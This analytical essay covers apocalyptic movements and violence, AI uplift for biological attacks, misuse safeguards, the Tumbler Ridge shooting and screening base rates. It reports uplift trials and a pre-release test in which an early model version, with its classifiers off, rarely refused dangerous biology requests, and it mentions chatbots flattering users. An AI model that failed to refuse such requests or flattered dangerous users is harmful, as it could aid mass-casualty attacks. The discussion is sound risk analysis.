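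Five episodes of collective violence between 1993 and 2000 prompted scholars to investigate the link between new religions and violence, according to *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article. They looked for what the violent groups had in common and found apocalyptic beliefs, charismatic leaders and closed communities. But *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements* (2002) points out that many peaceful movements have the same features, sometimes in the same combinations, so a list of these features cannot predict which groups will kill. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) likewise says that only a small fraction of unconventional religious movements have hostile doomsday beliefs and might become violent.

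Researchers chose the famous cases because they ended in violence, which creates selection bias. Suppose five of 1,000 apocalyptic groups become violent. All five have a charismatic leader, but so do 800 of the 995 peaceful groups. A researcher who studies only the violent groups will find a charismatic leader every time. Yet only 0.6 per cent of the groups with such a leader (five of 805) become violent, hardly more than the 0.5 per cent for all groups.

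Now suppose that four of the five violent groups had secretly bought illegal weapons, and so had 20 of the peaceful ones. The researcher would find this feature less often than a charismatic leader, but one in six of the groups that had it would have become violent. To tell which features matter, researchers must also count them in the peaceful groups.

Kelly's survivorship bias arises because groups that collapse leave few traces. Here the missing groups are those that stayed peaceful and attracted no attention. Chen Tao and the Freemen only partly fill this gap, because they became known by alarming reporters and the police. None of these theories rests on a study that began with a list of apocalyptic groups made before their outcomes were known, which would be better evidence.

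The cases can still rule out some explanations. Charismatic leadership, outside conflict and failed prediction were each present in at least one peaceful group and absent from at least one plot, so none of them is enough to cause violence or required for it.

### If an AI prediction passes its date

If people expected AI to destroy or transform the world by a certain year and neither happened, the consequences would depend on whether they had treated the date as a forecast or a prophecy.

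People revise a forecast when the evidence changes. A researcher might think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035, a 30 per cent chance that it will do so later, and a 20 per cent chance that it never will. If 2035 passes safely, the last two possibilities remain at odds of three to two, so the researcher should lower the chance of a catastrophe from 80 per cent to 60 per cent. The original forecast was not foolish, since it gave a 50 per cent chance that 2035 would pass safely. But someone who moves the date to 2040 and stays just as certain has ignored the evidence, unless there is a new reason to think the danger has grown.

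A prophecy defines a group when members who stop believing it would lose their friends, their home or their purpose. Asahara could hardly revise his prophecy, because he had claimed to be infallible. People who make forecasts about AI disagree in public, and most can change their minds without losing their place in a community. But some people may have given up a career or spent their savings because they expected the world to end. If they lived together and relied on each other for reassurance, they might come to treat a forecast as a prophecy, however careful the original reasoning was.

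Most people who fear AI would presumably be relieved if the predicted date of catastrophe passed. The danger is greater beforehand, when time seems to be running out and urgency makes extreme action seem justified to them. Wessinger observes that groups that feel persecuted may move their predicted date for the end closer, as Aum did. Forecasters have good reason to shorten their estimates when AI improves faster than they expected, so a shorter AI forecast is not in itself a sign that a group feels persecuted. It would be more worrying if the leader of a closed group moved the date closer after a quarrel with the police.

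Some believers would say that their warnings had prevented the catastrophe. Dorothy Martin said something similar about the light her group had spread, but the claim could be true of AI because governments can restrict a technology. It would be more credible if the believers had said in advance which measures would work and governments had then adopted them.

People who look forward to a transformation would be disappointed, not relieved, if it didn't come. They might decide that the technology needed more time, or that the change had already happened unnoticed. A few might blame regulators or AI companies for holding it back, which would be more dangerous. But the effects of disappointment are usually much milder. After Chen's prediction failed in front of the world's press, about half of his followers returned to Taiwan by May because of visa problems, and the rest moved with him to New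 York State to wait for the flying saucers.

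## Whether AI removes the obstacles that stopped earlier groups

People who worry about catastrophic misuse of AI often argue that some groups have wanted to cause mass death but failed because they lacked the ability. They conclude that because AI can supply that ability, a future group with the same wish is more likely to succeed.

R.I.S.E., the CSA and Aum Shinrikyo all sought mass death, and Guy Bartkus wanted all conscious life to end. Lack of ability only partly explains why such plans failed. That explanation fits Aum best, because its biological attacks harmed nobody even though it had money, scientists and years to work. But R.I.S.E. ended because two recruits went to the police, and the CSA's poison was still in storage when federal agents surrounded its farm. Nobody knows whether either group could have carried out its plan if left alone. Lack of ability was one obstacle among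 several, and AI might ease some of them without affecting the rest.

### Kallenborn and Ackerman on existential terrorism

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) define the term as action by an individual or non-state group that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not the attackers intend it.

On motive, they begin with the size of the world's population. Among eight billion people, they think it almost certain that at least a handful will decide to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder to do than several people working together, and the members of a group would nearly all have to want it. People sometimes join ordinary terrorist groups for the sake of a relative, a lover or a thrill, and few would accept the end of the world for such reasons. The group would need a shared ideology, and Kallenborn and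 Ackerman find three plausible candidates:

- the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can begin
- extreme environmentalism
- a strong form of negative utilitarianism, in which ending all human life is a way to end suffering

They knew of no attacker who had explicitly adopted the third. Bartkus came close two years later, though he had no group.

They then describe three ways terrorists could do existential harm. The first is an attack that destroys civilisation directly or provokes states into doing so, which would take extraordinary ability. The second is sabotage of something that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. That might take only modest ability, but it would achieve nothing unless an asteroid was on its way. The third, which also depends heavily on circumstances, is an unintended side effect, such as a government reacting to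 an attack by neglecting a greater danger. They judge the chance of terrorists succeeding in any of these ways to be "extremely low" for the foreseeable future, though not zero.

Kallenborn and Ackerman call their assessment preliminary, and it rests on judgement because no such attack has happened. Their threshold for existential harm is so high that an attack that killed a million people, which would be the worst act of terrorism in history, would not meet it. They have little doubt that terrorists who obtained biological weapons could cause mass casualties, so their conclusion is much less reassuring about mass death than about extinction.

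### What AI has changed since 2023

The paper warned that AI might lower the barriers considerably. Progress since then has affected at least three of its assumptions, though not all in the same direction.

Kallenborn and Ackerman assumed that attackers would need expertise far beyond that of a typical terrorist organisation. Some of that expertise no longer has to come from people. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Although a model can write software by itself, somebody still has to do any work in the physical world.

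The paper's most reassuring point was that an attack would probably require a group. If AI can do part of the work of several people, fewer people have to share the motive, and isolated misanthropes become more important. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought such individuals almost certainly exist, but expected that few ideologies could unite a group around the goal of extinction.

More hopefully, the third assumption no longer holds for the strongest AI models. When discussing future technologies, the paper gave little weight to safety standards because terrorists would ignore them. Terrorists can do that with a tool they own, but the strongest models run on their developers' computers, and users cannot simply ignore the developers' filters. The assumption still holds for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter.

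### The case for restraint and the case for concern

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, argues that AI will change terrorism gradually. Terrorists are usually conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose a whole network, while familiar methods are cheap and frightening enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment and fraud, and to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. AI cannot give a nervous beginner experience or create trust among conspirators.

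The public cases so far fit this view. The Palm Springs bomber allegedly consulted a chatbot. According to a charge sheet cited in the brief, a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 did too. Both attacks used conventional explosives.

But part of the brief's argument does not apply to apocalyptic groups, as Byman and Subrahmanian recognise. Supporters and political goals restrain most terrorists, so they see a bigger danger in cults, nihilists and others who want mass casualties or the end of the world. Aum was not conservative about weapons either, since it returned to its biological programme after repeated failures. The argument that such groups will hold back therefore depends mainly on practical difficulty, which AI might reduce.

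Some biosecurity researchers think that people put too much trust in practical difficulty. Many experts find it comforting that a would-be attacker would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire by doing laboratory work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia et al. (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak basis for security. They have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them.

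The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. CSIS accepts that even modest gains could be dangerous in the hands of determined people, and nobody on the other side has shown that AI makes a mass-casualty attack easy. They mainly disagree about how much an attacker's inexperience still protects the public, and experiments can partly test this.

### What controlled studies have found

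*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test whether a model could help someone misuse it. Researchers can question the model automatically, ask experts to play the attacker, or run an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI with people who don't. Uplift trials are the most informative because a model can be capable of giving an answer that a beginner would never manage to get from it.

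The clearest gains are in work done at a computer. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave 57 novices biology tasks, letting some use several leading models and limiting others to ordinary internet searches. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about 3.4 times as accurate, which is a large effect. The paper gives the increase as 4.16 times, but that figure compares odds, not percentages.

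*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects results from other studies. In an Anthropic trial of models released in 2025, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it. The ratio for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. The framework also lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts got no significant uplift from Claude 3. That model is now several generations old, so the result is little evidence of what an expert could do with a current one.

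Results from work in a real laboratory have been different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their misuse filters switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks chosen to stand in for more dangerous work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

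Those percentages represent four people and five people. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI had cut the completion rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raised it more than two and a half times. The researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no effect. These results suggest that AI in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, though it may have helped them a little.

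A later analysis makes the result less reassuring about current models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 are more accurate. Some of the beginners' difficulty therefore came from poor advice, which is now less common. But beginners may be unable to follow even good advice, so how much better they would do with today's models is unknown until somebody repeats the trial.

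The newest trial is too small to help much. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a test in which 20 novices wrote plans with the help of either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Eight of the ten people using Kimi and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because both groups used AI, the test could show whether Beam was more dangerous than a model already available, but not whether either model was more useful than a search engine. The zeros do suggest that people who do better on short questions can still be far from producing a workable plan.

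These studies measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their estimates directly. Their participants were volunteers working for a limited time, whereas Aum's members worked for years and believed that the fate of the world depended on them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist with about fifteen years in and around biodefence, examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. An uplift trial estimates how much AI helps someone who tries, but it cannot estimate how many people will try or how many of them the police will catch.

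### What developers say and do

AI developers treat the risk as serious. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. It rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical, the higher of the two levels, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 definitions, a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, lists separate tests for each level of biological capability.

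These ratings describe what a model could do, not how likely anyone is to misuse it. To reduce the risk of misuse, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for such requests and block them.

SecureBio tested both layers before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. On one set of dangerous requests, an early version with the classifiers turned off rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. Outside testing caught the first layer's failure, and the second layer still worked. But an earlier model had refused such requests even without classifiers, so a safeguard that works in one model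 may fail in the next.

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the company blocked the conversations voluntarily, and complains that no law required it to. AI may be more useful to people with scientific training than to the novices in most of the trials.

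Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Models already on sale are unaffected (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

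A company benefits from telling the world that its products are powerful and that it is careful with them, so statements like these deserve some skepticism. Holding back a product costs money, which makes the pause better evidence of real concern than a rating would be. But the decision is still voluntary, and Anthropic had earlier dropped its central promise to pause development if suitable safeguards were not ready, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

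Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. That is largely right for one company's models, but the worldwide risk depends more on the least protected model that is capable enough to help. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on one popular website in May 2026 and noted that many independent developers have little incentive to add safeguards. Most of those models are presumably far too weak to matter, but CSIS thinks the newest are probably not far behind those of the large companies.

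### Which obstacles AI might ease

The groups that failed faced obstacles of several kinds, and AI affects them unequally.

Lack of knowledge is the obstacle that AI most clearly reduces, as the computer-based trials show. AI's help with it would have mattered most to people like the two students who founded R.I.S.E., and less to Aum, which already had doctors and science graduates. AI's effect on hands-on skill is harder to judge. It had little measurable effect in 2025, and the best reason to expect a larger one now is that its advice has improved.

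AI can ease some organisational problems by doing routine work that used to require more members, such as translating, writing and research, but it does not decide who is in charge or make conspirators trust each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone actors mainly gain information, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into the capacity to act. If so, AI would most help groups that are already well organised, and few apocalyptic groups have been. AI also cannot make up for a leader's bad judgement. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, much as Asahara's disciples flattered him about their progress.

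Money is a smaller obstacle that AI could ease. CSIS expects AI to help terrorists raise funds through fraud, though it thinks most terrorists are worse at fraud than professional criminals. AI may also save a group money on wages, but the group would still have to pay for anything physical. Lack of money does not explain Aum's failures, since the group was willing to spend millions.

AI could make the most surprising difference to secrecy and loyalty. Someone who used software instead of recruits would have fewer potential informers to fear than the founders of R.I.S.E. did. But a commercial model can refuse to help, and its developer may notice the request, so consulting one in effect discloses the plan to a company. Models without such safeguards lack even the check that a recruit with a conscience could provide.

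AI also does not reliably prevent second thoughts like those that stopped Kerry Noble from bombing a church. A chatbot that agreed with everything he said might have strengthened his resolve beforehand, but nobody has tested whether it would have changed what he did once he was inside the church.

### Why the number of capable actors matters

Suppose that five groups want to cause mass death and that each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. (All the numbers here are invented.) The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If AI raises each group's chance to 5% and the number of groups able to make a serious attempt rises to fifty, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

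Changing one number at a time shows how much each contributes:

| | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| **5 groups** | 5% | 23% |
| **50 groups** | 39% | 92% |

In this example, having ten times as many groups does more harm than making each group five times as likely to succeed, but only because ten is more than five. When each group's chance of success is small, doubling the number of capable groups has almost the same effect as doubling that chance, so the number of groups matters as much as their skill.

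The calculation assumes that the groups are independent, so that one group's success or failure doesn't change the odds of another's. Groups that relied on the same AI model would not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's safeguards fail, and that each of the fifty groups has a 50% chance of success if they fail and no chance if they hold. Each group's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 92% to about 10%. If the safeguards did fail, however, about twenty-five groups would succeed, making the disaster much worse.

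Real attempts would also influence each other. After one success, governments and developers would tighten their defences, making later attempts harder, but the success might also inspire imitators.

Nobody knows either number. R.I.S.E., the CSA and Aum are only three groups, spread over about a quarter of a century, which suggests that few groups combine such a motive with a serious attempt. But that history comes from a time when mass killing generally required a group. If AI ever made it feasible for one person, the relevant number would be how many individuals want mass death rather than how many apocalyptic groups there are. Kallenborn and Ackerman give good reason to think that there are more such individuals than groups.

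## How dangerous believers might be detected

If AI lets individuals attempt what once took a group, police will have more people to look for and fewer accomplices to tip them off. Screening everyone who uses AI for signs of dangerous belief would work badly, even with a far better test than anyone has, because so few users are dangerous that most of the people flagged would be harmless.

### A good test for a rare plot

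Suppose a billion people use AI and 100 of them are plotting mass murder. A test that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people. About one in 10,000 of the people flagged would be a plotter. Investigating each of them for ten hours would take about ten million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 5,000 people.

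Plotters are hard to detect because their base rate, or share of the population, is one in ten million. Even a test with a very low rate of false alarms would flag far more innocent people than there are plotters.

Now suppose investigators use the same test on 100,000 people who have already done something relevant, such as threatening to kill or trying to get a weapon illegally, and 50 of them are plotters. The test would flag about 50 plotters and 100 others. One in three of those flagged would be a plotter, and checking them all would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The test is no more accurate than before, but the investigators chose whom to test based on conduct.

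Screening only the smaller group would miss the other 50 plotters, who had not yet done anything to put them in it. But if everyone were screened, those 50 would be hard to pick out from a million innocent people.

Apocalyptic beliefs are too common to narrow the search in the same way. A person's beliefs become useful once there is conduct to explain. If police find someone storing poison, it matters a great deal whether that person expects to outlive everyone else.

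The example also assumes too much about the test's accuracy. To show that a test catches 99% of plotters, researchers would need to try it on hundreds of known plotters, and there have been only a few.

### Lists of warning signs

Scholars and security services have tried to say which features of a group should cause concern. Wessinger lists thirteen, which fall roughly into four kinds:

- **Beliefs.** Members expect a violent end, believe in reincarnation and feel persecuted. They think that their true home is not on this planet, that conspirators are working against them, that other people are evil, or that a conflict with those people is coming.
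- **Leadership.** Members depend on one leader for salvation. The leader sets impossible goals, controls what they hear about the outside world, and gives them new identities or rearranges their marriages.
- **Relations with outsiders.** The group resists investigation, withdraws to a refuge or fights its enemies aggressively. It gives up seeking converts, and leaving it would cost members their friends and livelihood.
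- **Violence.** Small acts of violence become routine and grow more serious, as the punishments in Peoples Temple did.

She finds it reassuring when nobody is attacking the group and its members answer questions and cooperate with investigators, take part in neighbourhood life, and seek converts without preaching hatred or revolution. The absence of attackers depends on outsiders, so police, reporters and angry relatives can make a group less reassuring by attacking it.

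Wessinger warns that a group with many of the worrying features on her list will not necessarily become violent, and that police should never use the list to justify unnecessary aggression. She is right to be cautious, because she drew the list mostly from groups that had come to violent ends. The peaceful Chen Tao had ten of the features, while R.I.S.E. would have had few.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service wrote its own checklist in December 1999, when governments were nervous about the coming millennium. It looked for signs that a group was moving from belief to action, and settled on five:

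- more illegal activity, especially buying weapons
- a humiliation, such as a failed prophecy or the arrest of leaders on minor charges
- a move to the countryside
- more violent language
- a struggle over the leadership

These signs are more useful than a list of doctrines because they describe changes, and because some of them are crimes that police can investigate whatever the group believes. But most are also common among peaceful groups. Congregations quarrel over who should lead them, and many communes move to the countryside.

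The service reviewed published writing and reported no test of its list. It showed that the Order of the Solar Temple fitted the list, but it already knew how that group had ended. It also cited an estimate that about 400 groups worldwide expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. The best-known case of mass death among such groups that year was the Ugandan movement whose members died in March, so flagging every doomsday group as dangerous would have produced hundreds of false alarms.

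Until somebody tests the lists on groups whose outcomes are still unknown, the lists are best used as questions for an investigator to ask about a group they already have another reason to examine.

### Assessing individuals

Threat assessors, who judge whether a particular person is likely to attack, also use checklists. A well-known one for terrorism is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, developed by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy. Eight of its eighteen indicators describe behaviour that may call for urgent action, and the other ten describe longer-standing characteristics that may justify monitoring someone.

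In 2016 Meloy and Paul Gill, a researcher on terrorism, applied the tool to 111 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. They found that about 30% showed fewer than half of its indicators. Everyone in the sample was a terrorist, so the study could not measure false alarms. In a better test, Meloy and other colleagues later compared attackers with people who had worried the authorities but had not attacked, and found that some of the indicators were more common among the attackers. But the sample was small, and attackers made up a far larger share of it than of any real caseload, so the tool would produce many more false alarms in ordinary use.

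Julia Ebner, Christopher Kavanagh and Harvey Whitehouse looked for warning signs by comparing terrorists' manifestos with texts by people who had not attacked anyone. They searched for language suggesting identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. Such language was more typical of the terrorists, particularly when they also dehumanised their enemies and described a threat to their group's existence.

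The comparison covered too few texts to give a dependable error rate. Its method also suits people who kill for a group, such as Islamic State's fighters, better than someone like Guy Bartkus, who belonged to no group. A program that searched only for language about threats to existence would mostly find peaceful people, including researchers who think AI could cause human extinction.

These tools were designed to help trained assessors evaluate someone who has already raised concern. Modest evidence supports that use, but it does not support running the tools on everybody's conversations.

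### What AI companies do

AI companies see some conduct that police do not, because people describe their plans to chatbots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines the company's process. Automated systems flag possible violations, and trained staff then review them in context. The staff may dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. The company tells the police when it believes there is an imminent and credible risk to other people.

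Screening in stages makes sense because dangerous believers are rare, and each stage leaves fewer people for the next, more expensive one. But false alarms still do harm, because someone at the company has to read private conversations by novelists, frightened people and students of history to find out that they are harmless.

Companies can also check who their customers are. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside firm. Checks on identity or profession could similarly restrict the most sensitive scientific help to people with a legitimate need. They would be less useful against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had qualified doctors and scientists.

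The police also obtain information by requesting it from AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies in the first half of 2026. These requests usually require legal process, whereas a company decides for itself whether to refer a user to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

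In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The attack is the clearest public example of an AI company noticing a future killer and not telling the police, though it has no known connection with apocalyptic belief.

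OpenAI's automated systems flagged the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, before the shooting. Staff reviewed the account and considered referring it to the police, but only banned it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral.

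Van Rootselaar later used a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, and then shared the account with the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

The ban shows the weakness of acting on a warning without passing it on, because nobody outside the company learned that there was anything to worry about. Police can visit a home, speak to relatives and find out whether there are guns in the house. A company can do none of this, and once it has banned someone, it may no longer see what they are doing.

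OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it disagree about who decided not to tell the police. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI's own investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). No court has settled the matter. British Columbia's attorney general announced in July that the province would take legal action (Weichel, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*, 2026), and the province sued in California in September (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

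That month *Mother Jones* also described what it said were the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the conversations are genuine, they raise the separate possibility that the chatbot helped her.

A referral might have saved eight lives, but nobody can know. The police would have received it about eight months before the attack, and their options would have depended on what they found.

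The decision is also hard to judge from its outcome. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 people that year for conversations as alarming as hers, and only she went on to kill. Police would have had to look into 1,000 people to find one killer, which seems well worth doing when a first check may take an officer an afternoon. If there were 100,000 such people, the case for reporting them all would be much weaker. Outsiders cannot tell which number is closer to the truth.

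### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible before the shooting, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. She said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town.

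OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, and it will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. These alerts may do the most good, because they reach someone who knows the user and can act.

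OpenAI also said that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is about one user in a million or fewer, and the company is clearly not reporting everyone who says something alarming. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The figure would be much more informative alongside the number of accounts that staff reviewed and the number of referrals in which the police found a real danger. OpenAI could include both numbers in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish in early 2027.

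Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, because the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product. The Government of Canada has proposed some outside supervision in Bill C-34. The government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* states that chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in a crisis. Its *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when these services should notify the RCMP.

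### Privacy and freedom of belief

The bill's critics think it would lead companies to report too much. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* notes that companies would have to tell the commission what criteria they use, if any, for reporting users who might kill or seriously injure someone. It argues that this would encourage companies to hand over sensitive conversations that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

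As described, the bill would not require a company to report anyone, but the concern is still reasonable because of the incentives companies face. A company that doesn't report a future killer can expect lawsuits and terrible publicity, while a harmless person it reports may never find out. Companies will therefore be tempted to report more and more people, and each expansion will add many innocent people for every plotter. Publishing the criteria for reporting and the number of referrals that came to nothing would give the public some way to notice this expansion.

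Reporting too much could also make detection harder. Many people use chatbots for emotional support, and some tell them things they would not tell anyone else. If people with violent thoughts come to expect a chatbot to report them to the police, they may stop mentioning those thoughts. The company would then miss the warning, and the chatbot could not steer them towards help.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights involved. The section of Canada's Charter that guarantees freedom of expression also protects thought, belief and opinion, which is another reason to look for conduct rather than belief. A Seventh-day Adventist who awaits the return of Jesus, a philosopher who thinks nobody should have children and an engineer who expects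 AI to replace humanity are all entitled to their opinions. A system that treated those opinions as evidence of a plot would punish very large numbers of people for their beliefs and, judging by the arithmetic, would find almost no plotters.

Canadian law does not protect threats as expression, and an investigator can assess a threat without judging anyone's religion.

### What Waco suggests about policing

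Heavy policing can make a frightened group more dangerous, and the strongest evidence comes from the Branch Davidians. They believed they were God's community and that a satanic power they called Babylon would attack them. When armed federal agents raided their home near Waco, the prophecy seemed to be coming true. Wessinger argues that persecution of this kind strengthens a leader because followers see it as confirming the leader's prediction.

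She also thinks the authorities had gentler options. The Branch Davidians had cooperated with investigators several times, and many held jobs, ran businesses or met other people at gun shows. The siege that followed the raid ended these contacts and created the kind of isolation Wessinger lists as a warning sign. Agents also crushed the members' cars with tanks and made obscene gestures at them. On the last day, 74 people died in a fire, including 23 children.

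Officials relied on psychological diagnoses of David Koresh, the Branch Davidian leader, and paid too little attention to what his followers believed. Members checked his teachings against the Bible and told the negotiators so, but officials assumed they would obey him whatever he said. Because his authority depended on convincing them of his interpretation, an alternative reading of scripture might have offered a way out of the standoff.

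The Canadian Security Intelligence Service describes the general danger as a spiral in which the authorities apply pressure, the group takes it as persecution and prepares to defend itself, and its preparations bring more pressure. It counts even the arrest of leaders on minor charges as a humiliation that might provoke violence.

This conflicts with Bleek's advice to respond firmly to a group's early and lesser crimes. The effect of the 1990 arrests on Aum supports that advice. The CSA's surrender also shows that overwhelming force does not always lead to disaster.

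The cases are compatible if the outcome depends on how the authorities use their power. Police can investigate a kidnapping or an illegal weapon among believers as they would anywhere else. They are more likely to start a battle if they storm a home full of armed believers who expect an attack, or if they humiliate people who might otherwise come out. This judgement is based on a handful of sieges, and following it will not make every arrest safe.

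AI companies could set off a milder version of the same spiral. The man who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, for example, might have taken a sudden, unexplained ban as another attack. Giving the user a clear reason, a working appeals process and a referral to someone who can help would be less likely to confirm the delusion. Nobody has tested this, and in an emergency, stopping an attack matters more than the user's feelings.

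### Defectors, families and scholars

People who know a believer personally have often had better information than any checklist. Recruits exposed R.I.S.E., and a lawyer for the families of Aum's members was investigating the group more than five years before the subway attack. The difficulty with Aum was getting the authorities to act on what the families already knew.

Insiders are particularly valuable sources because groups hide their early violence from outsiders. Wessinger advises members to notice whether they are taking part in escalating violence. But members who notice may be too frightened to speak, or may have committed crimes themselves. Police could make reporting easier by protecting them, taking a first report seriously and, where the law allows, treating someone who comes forward early more leniently than someone who waits.

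Former members and relatives can also be wrong. Some are angry, some have a child who joined a religion they dislike, and exaggerated accusations can add to the hostility that makes a group feel besieged. Police should therefore check what they say. They can verify whether members are being held prisoner or a building contains weapons, but they learn very little from a claim that the leader has brainwashed everyone.

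Scholars of religion are better placed to explain dangerous believers than to detect them. They can tell police what a prophecy means to believers, whether a proposed deadline falls on a sacred date, and which concession a leader could accept without losing face. Wessinger recalls that she was reassured during the Waco siege by news that the FBI was consulting experts, but later realised that nobody she knew in her field was among them. By the time of the Freemen standoff, the FBI was asking such scholars for advice. Scholars are less likely to discover a secret weapons programme, because they usually see only what a group chooses to show them.

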